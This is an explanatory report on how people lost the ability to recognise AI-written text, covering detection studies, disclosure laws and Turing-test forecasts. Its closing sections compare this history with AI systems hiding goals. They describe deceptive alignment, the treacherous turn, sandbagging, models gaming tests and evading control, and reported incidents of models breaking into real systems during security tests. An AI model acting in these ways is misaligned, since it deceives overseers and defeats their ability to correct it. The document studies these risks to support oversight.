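Readers can warn each other in reviews even if Amazon doesn't show buyers which books contain AI text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* analysed 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 bestsellers in eight categories. A language model scored each review for whether the reader suspected that an AI had written the book. It flagged 38 (4.4%), but a closer look showed that two of those contained no such claim. The sample consists of reviews that other customers had found helpful, plus extra one-star reviews, so suspicion may be rarer among reviews in general.

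Books about generative AI attracted most of the suspicion. Of their 37 critical reviews, 13 (35%) alleged AI authorship, all of them about the same three titles. In the other categories, the share was below 6%.

Some reviewers backed their accusations with evidence. One wrote that a gardening guide's author didn't exist and that its photographs showed the wrong plants. Other accusations were certainly false. In 2024 and 2025, reviewers accused two books of being AI-written that were published in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. About a fifth of the accusers gave no evidence, and some took bad grammar as a sign of AI, though experienced readers know that people make more grammatical mistakes than models do.

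Reviews that strongly criticised a book as shallow were also more likely to express suspicion of AI writing if the book was about AI or machine learning (13%) than if it was about history, gardening or self-help (4%). Books about AI may really contain more AI text, but honest authors in that field are also more likely to face an accusation that is almost impossible to disprove.

The accusations didn't seem to hurt sales. Accused books had a median bestseller rank of 5.5 in their category, compared with 7 for the others. All of them were already bestsellers, though, so the study can't show whether suspicion keeps other books off the list. The most accused title averaged 4.1 stars from 4,603 ratings, although half of its most helpful critical reviews said an AI had written it. The study suggests that Amazon could alert buyers when several reviewers independently cite concrete evidence, such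 as an author who doesn't exist. The complaints about the 2018 and 2019 books would not have triggered an alert.

### Wikipedia's rule on AI text

Wikipedia's volunteer editors normally discuss an article for a week before they delete it. In August 2025 the English edition adopted a rule that lets administrators delete some AI-written pages immediately. The rule applies only if the page contains something a person would have removed after reading it, such as a chatbot's message to its user or a reference to a source that doesn't exist.

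Wikipedia's rule relies on detecting only AI text that nobody checked. It carries little risk for honest writers, because people rarely end an encyclopedia article with an offer to expand it. The rule misses AI text that someone spent a few minutes tidying, but Wikipedia's editors can accept that because an article with real sources and no errors does less harm than one with invented references.

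### Bot labels and disclosure laws

Since July 2019, California has prohibited using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law might not cover a bot account that poses as a human to argue about religion or family life. Since January 2026, another California law has required companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable user might think they were human. The state's law on marking AI-generated content covers images, video and audio but not text.

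The European Union's rules are broader. Tridwip (2026), in *EU introduces world’s first AI law*, sets out the duties in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act:

- People must be told when they are dealing directly with an AI system.
- Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must add marks that software can read.
- Organisations must label deepfakes, and also AI-generated text for the public unless a person has reviewed it or taken editorial control.

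The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing these rules on 2 August 2026, the day they took effect, according to *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026). On 2 December, BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* reported that the marking duty applied from that date, probably because systems already on the market had been given four extra months. Either way, all of Article 50 was in force by early December 2026. The EU postponed other parts of the Act, including penalties for high-risk systems (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*).

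It is too early to say how well Article 50 works, but it has clear limits. Reviewed text is exempt, so a newspaper can publish a model's article without a label if an editor has read it. Readers therefore can't assume that a person wrote an unlabelled article. The marks have to survive editing, but rewriting a text usually weakens a watermark. Someone who runs a downloaded model with a persona prompt can leave out both the mark and the announcement, and a labelling rule is unlikely to deter someone planning fraud.

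The marking duty is another sign that lawmakers think software can reliably recognise AI text if the companies that produce it cooperate, even when readers can't.

### Checking that an account belongs to a person

Platforms can also check the account holder instead of the text. After the r/changemyview experiment came to light, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said in May 2025 that the company would work with outside services to confirm that some users were human. World, a company that offers this kind of check, scans a person's irises and issues a digital credential meant to show that the holder is a unique person without revealing a name.

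This would make large operations harder. Someone who wanted 34 verified accounts, as many as the Zurich team ran, would need 34 people willing to be scanned or to lend their credentials. A fraudster could pay them, but each extra account would cost money, whereas a new email address costs almost nothing.

Honest users bear much of the burden of verification. People post on Reddit about abuse, illness and crime because nobody there knows who they are. Some of them would rather leave than hand over an identity document or a scan of their eyes, even to a company that promised not to keep it. Verification can show that a person holds the account, but not whether that person wrote the comment or copied it from a chatbot.

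## How fast the decline was and how forecasts fared

Schools and platforms mostly responded after ordinary readers had lost the ability to recognise machine text. Published scores don't directly show how quickly that happened, because researchers often changed the judges, texts and rules along with the model. The table groups results from tests that kept most of these the same. Its dates are when each model became available, not when researchers tested it.

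| Test | Judges | Model | Judges right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading short passages | Untrained online workers | GPT-2 (November 2019) | 58% | 0.41 |
| Reading short passages | Untrained online workers | GPT-3 (June 2020) | 50% | 0 |
| Two-party chat, persona | Volunteers | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 58% | 0.42 |
| Two-party chat, persona | Prolific workers | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 56.5% | 0.34 |
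| Two-party chat, persona | Undergraduates | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 47% | −0.19 |
| Three-party chat, no persona | Undergraduates and Prolific workers | GPT-4o (May 2024) | 79% | 1.14 |
| Three-party chat, no persona | Undergraduates and Prolific workers | GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 64% | 0.51 |
| Three-party chat, persona | Undergraduates and Prolific workers | GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 27% | −0.87 |
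| Finding the machine's answer in a pair | People who judged one pair each | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 77% | 1.36 |
| Finding the machine's answer in a pair | People who judged one pair each | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 66% | 0.77 |

The d′ values for reading and two-party chat can be compared with each other. Values for pairs are best compared only within the same test, because researchers calculate d′ for pairs in more than one way.

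People's ability to identify AI writing declined fastest in reading. In an experiment by Clark and colleagues, readers could tell GPT-2's text from human text slightly better than chance, but they did no better than chance with GPT-3, which came out only seven months after the full GPT-2. The decline was slower than those release dates suggest, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and the full model already existed in February 2019, about 16 months before GPT-3 came out. The experiment may also have put GPT-2 at a disadvantage by giving both models three human-written examples before each text, which was how OpenAI had tested GPT-3 but not how people usually used GPT-2.

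In live chat, d′ differs by 0.08 between the two rows for GPT-4, which had different judges and procedures. The fall to −0.19 with GPT-4o is much larger, so the newer model probably explains most of it. The three-party test by Jones and Bergen gives a cleaner comparison, because interrogators from the same two groups faced both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which was given a persona. Their accuracy was 15 points lower with GPT-4.5, which came out nine months after GPT-4o.

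Giving GPT-4.5 a persona lowered d′ by another 1.4, more than twice the difference between the two models. The speed of the decline in chat therefore depended at least as much on good prompts as on better models.

People's ability to recognise a model's ordinary style fell more slowly. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, d′ dropped by 0.59 between two models released 29 months apart, and people could still identify GPT-5's answer about two-thirds of the time. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and have less reason to make them sound like a particular kind of person.

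Volunteers who chatted with GPT-4 could tell it from a human about as well as Clark's readers could with GPT-2, although GPT-4 came out more than three years later. Conversation seems to have been harder to imitate than a short passage. In the better-controlled of Rathi and colleagues' two experiments, people who only read the transcripts did nearly as well as those who chatted, so being able to ask questions probably wasn't the main reason.

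### How long the detection window lasted

The detection window is the period in which AI systems can try to deceive but are still usually caught. If "usually caught" means that judges do better than chance, the window ranges from almost nothing to more than five years, depending on the judge.

The online workers in the experiment by Ippolito and colleagues were already guessing in 2019, with text from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, so they had almost no window in which they could tell AI text from human text. Clark's readers had a window of seven months, or 16 if it starts with GPT-2's announcement. On a stricter definition they never had one, because they called only 48% of GPT-2's passages machine-written. Research often takes longer than seven months, and the paper by Clark and colleagues came out in 2021, about a year after the window had closed.

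In live chat, people lost the ability to tell AI from humans over about two years, from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, the first language model that came close to passing, to that of GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The decline took only 14 months if GPT-4o's result in the two-party test counts as the end point. The starting point is also debatable. Programs had been trying to pass as people at the Loebner contests since 1991, and judges had mostly caught them, so one could equally count from then and get more than thirty years. More motivated interrogators might also have kept catching GPT-4.5 for longer.

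Russell and colleagues hired five practised readers who, as a group, still reliably caught articles by o1-Pro, the latest model in the experiment. OpenAI released o1-Pro almost six years after it announced GPT-2. The experiment can't show whether the same people would catch articles by a model from 2026. One of the five had already become worse at spotting AI articles with o1-Pro, which came out only seven months after GPT-4o.

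### Turing's three predictions

Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. He thought this would take a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits, or 125 megabytes. The Llama model in Jones and Bergen's test has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 6,500 times as much space at 16 binary digits each.

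Turing's prediction hadn't come true by 2000. At the Loebner contest that January, judges mistook humans for computers ten times but never mistook a computer for a human, according to Jack Copeland, who edited a collection of Turing's writings. Copeland also points out that some commentators have reported the prediction backwards, as a claim that computers would fool interrogators 70% of the time.

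Turing predicted that by about 2000, interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. Language models reached that mark in his three-party game in Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiment, about 25 years late. Even when the models were given no persona, interrogators were right only 64% of the time with GPT-4.5 and 62% with Llama. With a persona, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games, so it also met the reversed version of the mark, which requires interrogators to be wrong at least 70% of the time. Earlier results are weaker evidence. Eugene Goostman's 33% in 2014 came from a very small sample. Interrogators were right about GPT-4 only 58% of the time in 2023, but they talked to one witness at a time.

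Turing's mark, a machine winning 30% of its games, is easier to reach than it sounds. A machine can reach it against interrogators with a fair amount of skill, since being right 70% of the time in a three-party game corresponds to a d′ of 0.74. ELIZA, a program from 1966, came within three percentage points of the mark in 2025, when it won 27% of its games against Prolific workers.

When judges meet one witness at a time, a program can hold their accuracy to 70% or less without fooling many of them. Copeland cites a test of PARRY in which judges made five mistakes in ten interviews, but in four of the five they mistook a human for the program.

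In a 1951 radio talk, Turing set a harder condition for roughly the same date. He thought it would probably be "extremely difficult to guess" by the end of the century whether a man or a machine was answering typed questions. The 2025 results meet this condition too, at least for five-minute conversations.

Turing sounded much less optimistic a year later, in a radio discussion recorded in January 1952. When the mathematician Max Newman remarked that a machine would not stand a chance for a long time if judges could ask anything, Turing agreed and said it would take "at least 100 years". In the test he had in mind, a jury of people who weren't experts on machines would question one witness at a time, and the machine would pass if it fooled a "considerable proportion" of the jurors. It could use tricks such as pausing before it answered or making spelling mistakes, and Jones and Bergen's systems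 later did both.

GPT-4o passed as human in 77% of its conversations with undergraduates, who could ask it anything. If that counts as passing the Turing test, Turing's 1952 prediction that it would take at least 100 years was too pessimistic by at least 27 years.

Copeland reads that prediction more strictly, as requiring the machine to fool judges as often as a man pretending to be a woman does in Turing's original game. GPT-4 Turbo clearly failed by that standard in the experiment by Temtsin and colleagues, where the men fooled interrogators in 57% of games. GPT-4.5's 73% in Jones and Bergen's experiment suggests that it could have matched those men, but Jones and Bergen didn't run the game between a man and a woman, and their interrogators may have been easier to fool.

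The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science rejects every claimed pass of the Turing test, saying that no reported test has followed Turing's specifications. This objection is hard to assess because the same entry says that Turing didn't specify a time limit or a number of games, and that scholars disagree about how to score the games. The latest claimed pass it lists is by ChatGPT-4, so it doesn't discuss GPT-4.5's result.

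### The bet between Kurzweil and Kapor

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. They wrote detailed rules to avoid arguments about what counts as passing, and published them as *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002).

Three judges each interview a computer and three people by text message, for two hours per interview, which adds up to 24 hours. The judges then say whether each witness is human and rank all four from least to most human. The computer has to meet two conditions:

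- At least two of the three judges call it human.
- Its median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

A computer could fail even if the judges couldn't tell it from the people. If each judge picked one of the four at random as the machine and ranked them at random, the computer would meet the first condition about 84% of the time, but the second only somewhat more than half the time. The rules require at least three trials per session but don't specify how many the computer must pass.

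Kurzweil has not used a doubtful pass of the Turing test to claim he won his bet. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), which puts the stake at $20,000, reports that he found the chatbot Eugene Goostman lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

The bet's conditions are far more demanding than those of any test so far. Jones and Bergen's longest games lasted 15 minutes, and the interrogator had to divide that time between two witnesses. Kurzweil has until the end of 2029. He can ask for an earlier test, but whoever requests one must raise the money for it, and the foundation that administers the bet needn't hold more than two before the final one. The bet could therefore stay open for years after a computer becomes able to pass.

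Forecasters disagree about how likely Kurzweil is to win. On Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts, the estimate was 85% in October 2025 (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). A month later, users of the play-money prediction market Manifold put it at 52%, according to a related question listed under *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. Both groups could already have known that GPT-4.5 had won most of its five-minute games, so that result didn't settle the question for them.

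### Metaculus on shorter and longer tests

No program ever won the Loebner Prize's silver medal. *On the Loebner Silver Prize*, a blog post from 2023, describes the format used in 2018. Four judges each questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes in every round, and a program had to fool half the judges to win silver. The post quotes Steve Worswick, whose program won the lesser bronze medal that year, as saying that a program doesn't seem very human if it gives the exact figure when a judge asks for the population of Norway.

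Metaculus users made several forecasts about this level of performance. Only five forecasters answered *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), and their median answer was July 2031. The site eventually resolved the question as ambiguous because the contest had not run since 2019. The 791 forecasters who answered *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* put the chance at 60%.

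On a third question, forecasters predicted when a "weakly general" AI would appear, with a silver-level Turing test as one of four requirements. Their forecast moved from 2050 in early 2020 to October 2042, and then to January 2026 about a year later, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Some of this change came from new forecasters joining, as their number grew from about 20 to 747 over the same period.

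In 2023 the site's users gave a 25% chance that such a system would exist by July 2024. The blog post's author found this hard to imagine, and thought the Turing test was the hardest of the four requirements. That scepticism about 2024 looks justified, since judges in three-party tests still caught the models then available more than 90% of the time.

Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games are the closest thing to a silver-level test since then. GPT-5 and Llama each won more than half of their games, and the medal required half. But the Loebner judges had 25 minutes and more experience, so these results don't show that either model would have won the medal.

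Another Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), sets a much harder test. The conversation must last at least two hours, and both the judges and the human witnesses must have expert knowledge of how AI systems fail. The human witnesses must also help the judges as much as they can. The pass mark is low, since at least half the judges must rate the AI as more human than at least a fifth of the human witnesses. In October 2025 the estimate was May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. A similar market, Manifold's *AGI When?*, was still open in May 2026.

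Expert surveys are harder to compare with this record. In them, AI researchers have mostly predicted when machines would do particular tasks or whole jobs better than people, not when judges would no longer be able to tell the two apart. A forecast for general AI can't substitute for that second prediction, even if passing a Turing test is one of the requirements, because a system might pass the test years before it met the others.

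### Why forecasts were both too early and too late

The forecasts all used the name "Turing test" for very different tasks.

| Forecast | Length of conversation | Judges | Forecast date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 5 minutes | Average people | About 2000 | Met in 2025 |
| Turing, 1951 | Not stated | Not stated | About 2000 | Met in 2025 for short chats |
| Turing, 1952 | Not stated | Non-experts | 2052 or later | Arguably met by 2025 |
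| Kurzweil, 2002 | 2 hours per witness | Three, chosen by a committee | By the end of 2029 | Not shown |
| Metaculus, silver level | 25 minutes per pair | Experienced judges | 60% chance by 2026 | Not shown |
| Metaculus, long test | At least 2 hours | AI experts | May 2029 | Not shown |

Models have met the conditions that involve ordinary judges and short conversations. For the other conditions, "not shown" doesn't mean that a model failed the test. A two-hour test with experts is expensive to run, and the contest that offered the silver medal closed just as language models were becoming good at conversation. A forecast can therefore seem to have set too early a date only because nobody has run the test it depends on.

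Forecasters also tended to treat the test as a measure of intelligence. Under the rules of Kurzweil's bet, a computer that judges can't identify as a machine has shown human-level intelligence. In practice, passing has also depended on what the interrogator thought a machine would sound like and on how well the machine hid what it knew. GPT-4.5 was just as capable without its persona but won only half as many games. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the progress of AI correctly and still been wrong by years about when people would mistake it for a human.

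### Whether anyone predicted scores below 50%

None of these forecasts gave a date or a probability for interrogators picking the machine over a real person most of the time. Nothing in Turing's 1950 passage suggests that he expected judges to do worse than guessing, although his 70% limit allows any lower score. In 1952 he worried instead that jurors would call every witness a machine without thinking about it.

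The closest thing to a prediction is the footnote in OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 that raised the possibility of scores below 50%, without a date or an estimate of how likely this was. Jones and Bergen tested whether their models would beat the human witnesses, but mainly as a stricter statistical check. They had already compared several models and prompts in a preliminary study, and they knew of nobody who had proposed that a model must beat humans to pass.

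Most forecasters asked how close a machine could come to seeming human, which treats a real person as the upper limit. To expect a machine to seem more human than a real person, they would have had to predict that judges would be wrong about how people write as well as how machines do. The rules for Kurzweil's bet do allow for this result, because a judge can rank the computer above all three people, but the computer can win without ever ranking first.

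## Passing as human compared with hiding goals

Some researchers worry that an AI system could hide its goals, behaving well while people watch and pursuing something else when it can. The danger depends partly on whether early attempts would be clumsy enough to catch and whether developers would then have time to fix the cause. Machine text is one of the few cases in which researchers measured people's ability to see through an AI system until most people had lost it. It is an imperfect precedent for hidden goals, because judging who wrote a text is a different task from judging what a system is trying to do.

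### The argument from precedent

OpenAI is a prominent supporter of iterative deployment, the practice of releasing AI systems in steps so that developers can correct faults in one before releasing the next. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists learning from deployment among the company's core principles. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI attributes its caution over GPT-2 to an older view that powerful AI would arrive in one jump. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, each helping developers make the next one safe.

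Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who co-wrote its 2019 report on GPT-2, accused the company of rewriting its history, according to Fortune (2025). He also thought the post tilted OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. GPT-2's staged release supports his accusation, since it was iterative deployment, though it wasn't called that.

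OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the method worked. During limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI saw failures that its pre-release tests had not caught. It paused access, wrote new tests, trained the model further and began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions. It then restored limited access.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a way this method could fail, which he called the "treacherous turn". In this scenario, an AI cooperates while it is weak, whatever its goals are, because people could otherwise shut it down or change it. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, explains that the AI loses this reason to cooperate once it is capable enough to do as it likes. If Bostrom is right, good behaviour from a weak AI is poor evidence of how a strong one will behave.

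The same entry quotes a reply by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argued in 2016 that it would be much easier for a system with limited resources to learn to have human values than to fake them, because lies quickly get complicated to maintain. A system that tried to fake them would probably slip up early, a scenario known as the "sordid stumble".

Bostrom and Goertzel disagree largely about the detection window. A system might try to deceive people long before it is any good at it, or it might be good at it almost from the start. Someone who expects a short window could cite the history of machine text, in an argument with five premises:

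- People could once usually tell machine text from human text.
- That period was short.
- It ended.
- Developers and institutions fixed little while it lasted.
- Systems that hide their goals would follow the same course.

### Two kinds of deception

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. A machine that passes a Turing test leaves the interrogator with a false belief about what it is, while a system that hides a goal leaves people with a false belief about what it is trying to do.

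Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, defines one form of hiding goals as deceptive alignment. The system has goals that its designers don't want, and deceives them because they might otherwise retrain it or restrict its access. It behaves well when it seems likely that someone is checking, and badly otherwise.

Passing as human and hiding goals can each happen without the other. A chatbot that introduces itself as an AI could still have a hidden goal. GPT-4.5 misled interrogators about what it was, but it was following the researchers' instructions. CICERO, one of the examples in the survey by Park and Goldstein's group, played against people who didn't know it was a program, but it could have misled them about its next move even if they had known.

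Many results in the reading tests don't fit the survey's definition, because nothing rewarded GPT-3 for misleading its readers. Much of this history therefore shows AI systems getting better at imitation, which is weaker evidence of how quickly a system would improve at deceiving people on purpose.

The two deceptions also need different remedies. The survey recommends "bot-or-not" laws, and California and the European Union now have such rules. These laws can require a company to disclose that its chatbot is an AI, but the company can't disclose a hidden goal of the chatbot's that it hasn't discovered. For hidden goals, the survey proposes strict risk assessments for systems capable of deception, and research on detecting deception.

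Later work focuses more on AI systems deceiving their developers. *Preparing for AI Systems That Deceive Developers* (2026) divides the problem into three stages. A system might comply selectively in training to preserve its existing preferences, game developers' pre-release tests, or evade control once in use. Deception at the first two stages would interfere with the process meant to correct it. GPT-3's articles posed no such problem, because its training didn't depend on whether readers recognised them as machine-written.

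Another survey, also called *AI Deception* (2025), bases its definition of deception on research on animal signals. It concludes that sufficiently capable systems with an incentive to deceive "inevitably" do so when circumstances trigger it. That claim is much stronger than the evidence from machine text can support, because people supplied both the incentive and the instructions in the Turing tests.

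### Was there a window, and did anyone use it?

The first two premises hold for ordinary judges, but only barely when the judges are reading text. The window lasted about two years in live chat and at most 16 months for Clark's readers.

Unaided, untrained people mostly lost the ability to tell AI from humans, but the best detectors became more accurate even as the models improved. A team looking for hidden goals would have more in common with the developers of those detectors than with a Mechanical Turk worker reading recipes.

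This comparison is a little too favourable to the team. Detector developers can collect as much labelled machine text as they like, but nobody has a large collection of AI systems known to have developed hidden goals by themselves. The team therefore can't train or test its tools the same way.

Little changed before ChatGPT appeared. Researchers built early detectors, but most universities, publishers and lawmakers acted only afterwards. Although OpenAI worried about people misusing GPT-2, developers had little wish to make their models write less like people, because humanlike writing made a better product. Jakesch and colleagues suggested giving AI a recognisable "accent", but companies would have had to make their models sound less natural on purpose.

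A hidden goal is different, because it could harm the developer too. Some evidence suggests that companies respond when they see such a problem. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. The premise that little was fixed is therefore accurate as history, but it is a poor guide to what developers would do about a hidden goal they had noticed, and it doesn't help with one they had missed.

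### Would hidden goals follow the same course?

Language models had an unusually direct route to passing as human, because they train on human text and researchers refined the prompts they used to make them play a person. Developers don't train their products to hide goals in this way, and they try to prevent them from doing so.

Training could still reward concealment by accident. If developers reward answers that look honest and helpful, a model that only appears honest and helpful can score as well as one that is. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, says it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game alignment tests, which check whether a system does what its developers intend. She also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

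Goertzel's argument doesn't apply to passing as human. A language model can pass only by imitation, because it can't become a person, but it could, in principle, acquire the values its developers want. The success of persona prompts is therefore no evidence that faking values is easier than having them. A model playing a shy teenager in a five-minute chat also has very little to keep consistent, whereas a system with a hidden goal might have to behave consistently over months of work.

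Investigators would also have far more evidence than a judge in a Turing test. They can read records of millions of actions, run the same model again under different conditions, and examine the numbers inside it. Weak cues add up over that many actions if they recur, but if a system acted on its hidden goal only in rare circumstances, a million records of ordinary work might contain no trace of it.

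The greatest difficulty in detecting hidden goals is that nobody has known answers to check the verdicts against. In the reading tests and Turing tests, researchers knew who had written every text, so they could count the wrong verdicts. When investigators find no hidden goal, they may be right or they may have missed one, and they can't tell which from the result. People could therefore lose the ability to detect hidden goals without anyone noticing, whereas anyone who read the experiments on machine text could see that people had lost the ability to recognize it.

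No one knows how many AI accounts on forums have gone unnoticed. Their operators know which accounts are AI and can admit it, as the Zurich team did, but a developer may not know that its model has a hidden goal.

Investigators can miss something even when they know what to look for. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three such incidents in July 2026. In August, while gathering material for an outside evaluator, the company found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

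Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The four incidents were break-ins rather than hidden goals, and they left addresses and commands that software could search for. Even so, the company learned of its mistake only because it was preparing the files for someone else.

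### How well people detect lies

People have had much longer to practise detecting each other's lies, but they are only modestly good at it. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined research from 206 documents, with 24,483 judges. The judges had no training or special aids and had to tell lies from truths as they heard them. On average, they were right 54% of the time, recognising 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

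People judging whether statements were lies correctly flagged 47% of the lies and wrongly flagged 39% of the true statements, which gives a d′ of about 0.2. Interrogators did better at detecting GPT-4 in the controlled two-party test, with a d′ of 0.34. The people judging lies also tended to believe what they were told, calling 57% of all statements true, much as readers tend to call a text human.

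In *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), Maria Hartwig and Bond concluded that people are bad at detecting lies mainly because liars give off too few useful cues, rather than because judges rely on the wrong ones. Machine text, by contrast, often contained plenty of useful cues, which software and practised readers found but ordinary readers missed or misread.

It matters which of the two a hidden goal would resemble. If a system's behaviour contains signs that people misread, better training and tools could help, as they did with text. If its ordinary behaviour contains almost no signs, investigators would have to create situations that produce them, or look inside the model. The 54% figure applies to people judging other people without help. It is a reason not to trust a developer's impression that a model seems honest, but it doesn't predict how well a well-equipped investigation would do.

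### Searching for planted goals

Researchers can train a goal or behaviour into a model themselves and ask others to find it, so that the right answer is known. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of getting high scores from the software that rated its answers in training, including by exploiting that software's mistakes. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the goal. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it.

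This result is encouraging, and it fits the idea that investigators with full access have an advantage over judges in a Turing test. But the experiment tested only one model with one goal, and only one team failed, so it's unclear how much that team's limited access mattered. The teams also weren't given any harmless models to examine, so the experiment couldn't measure how often they would raise false alarms.

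*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added harmless models and got a much worse result. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability in a test, so the models that did it were hiding their abilities rather than their goals. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A second team of three or four people had a combined 160 hours to identify those two.

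They classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three harmless ones, which the first team had given odd but innocent habits. In a second phase, with another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they caught the one they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly.

With so few models, someone tossing a coin for each one would get one or none right about 19% of the time, so this result doesn't show that the investigators did worse than guessing. The first team was also trying to defeat the second, so its models may have been harder to judge than ones that go wrong by accident. Even so, skilled people with weeks of working time between them couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of model apart.

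In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human investigators with an AI one, which let them run the search thousands of times. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country. They also trained each model not to admit its behaviour. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

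With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most useful extra tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. Success depended heavily on the behaviour. With conversation alone, the investigator identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a habit of deferring to users in only 17.

Tools for looking inside the models helped only a little. Five such tools raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the investigator, which sometimes didn't use the tool, failed to separate the evidence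 from noise, or drew no conclusion from it.

These percentages can't be compared with a judge's accuracy in a Turing test, because they are hit rates: every model in AuditBench had something to find. Ten guesses per run is also generous. But Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and the newest models might do much better, as they have certainly become much better at recognising machine prose.

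It is also unclear how well planted behaviours represent goals that a model might develop on its own. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that reasons about its own strategy could be easier to catch, because its reasoning may be visible, or harder to catch, because it could adapt to the investigation.

### Judging real models in 2026

Anthropic tried to make this kind of judgement about its own models in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). It argues that they are "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that shows up across their behaviour. It bases this on experience with earlier models, how it trained the current ones, and its tests of them. Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and some misalignment may appear only in particular situations and be harder to find than it expects.

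Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

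METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR's reason for agreeing is close to saying that there is still time before models become dangerous. If the models are safe mostly because they can't yet do enough harm, that reassurance weakens as they become more capable. Supporters of iterative deployment could answer that this is the right time to learn from the models' mistakes. But developers would have to notice the mistakes that matter, and METR was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

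Models with planted goals could serve as a control, as ELIZA does in a Turing test. If investigators found most of the planted goals and rarely flagged harmless models, then finding nothing in a real model with the same methods would be much better evidence that it was safe.
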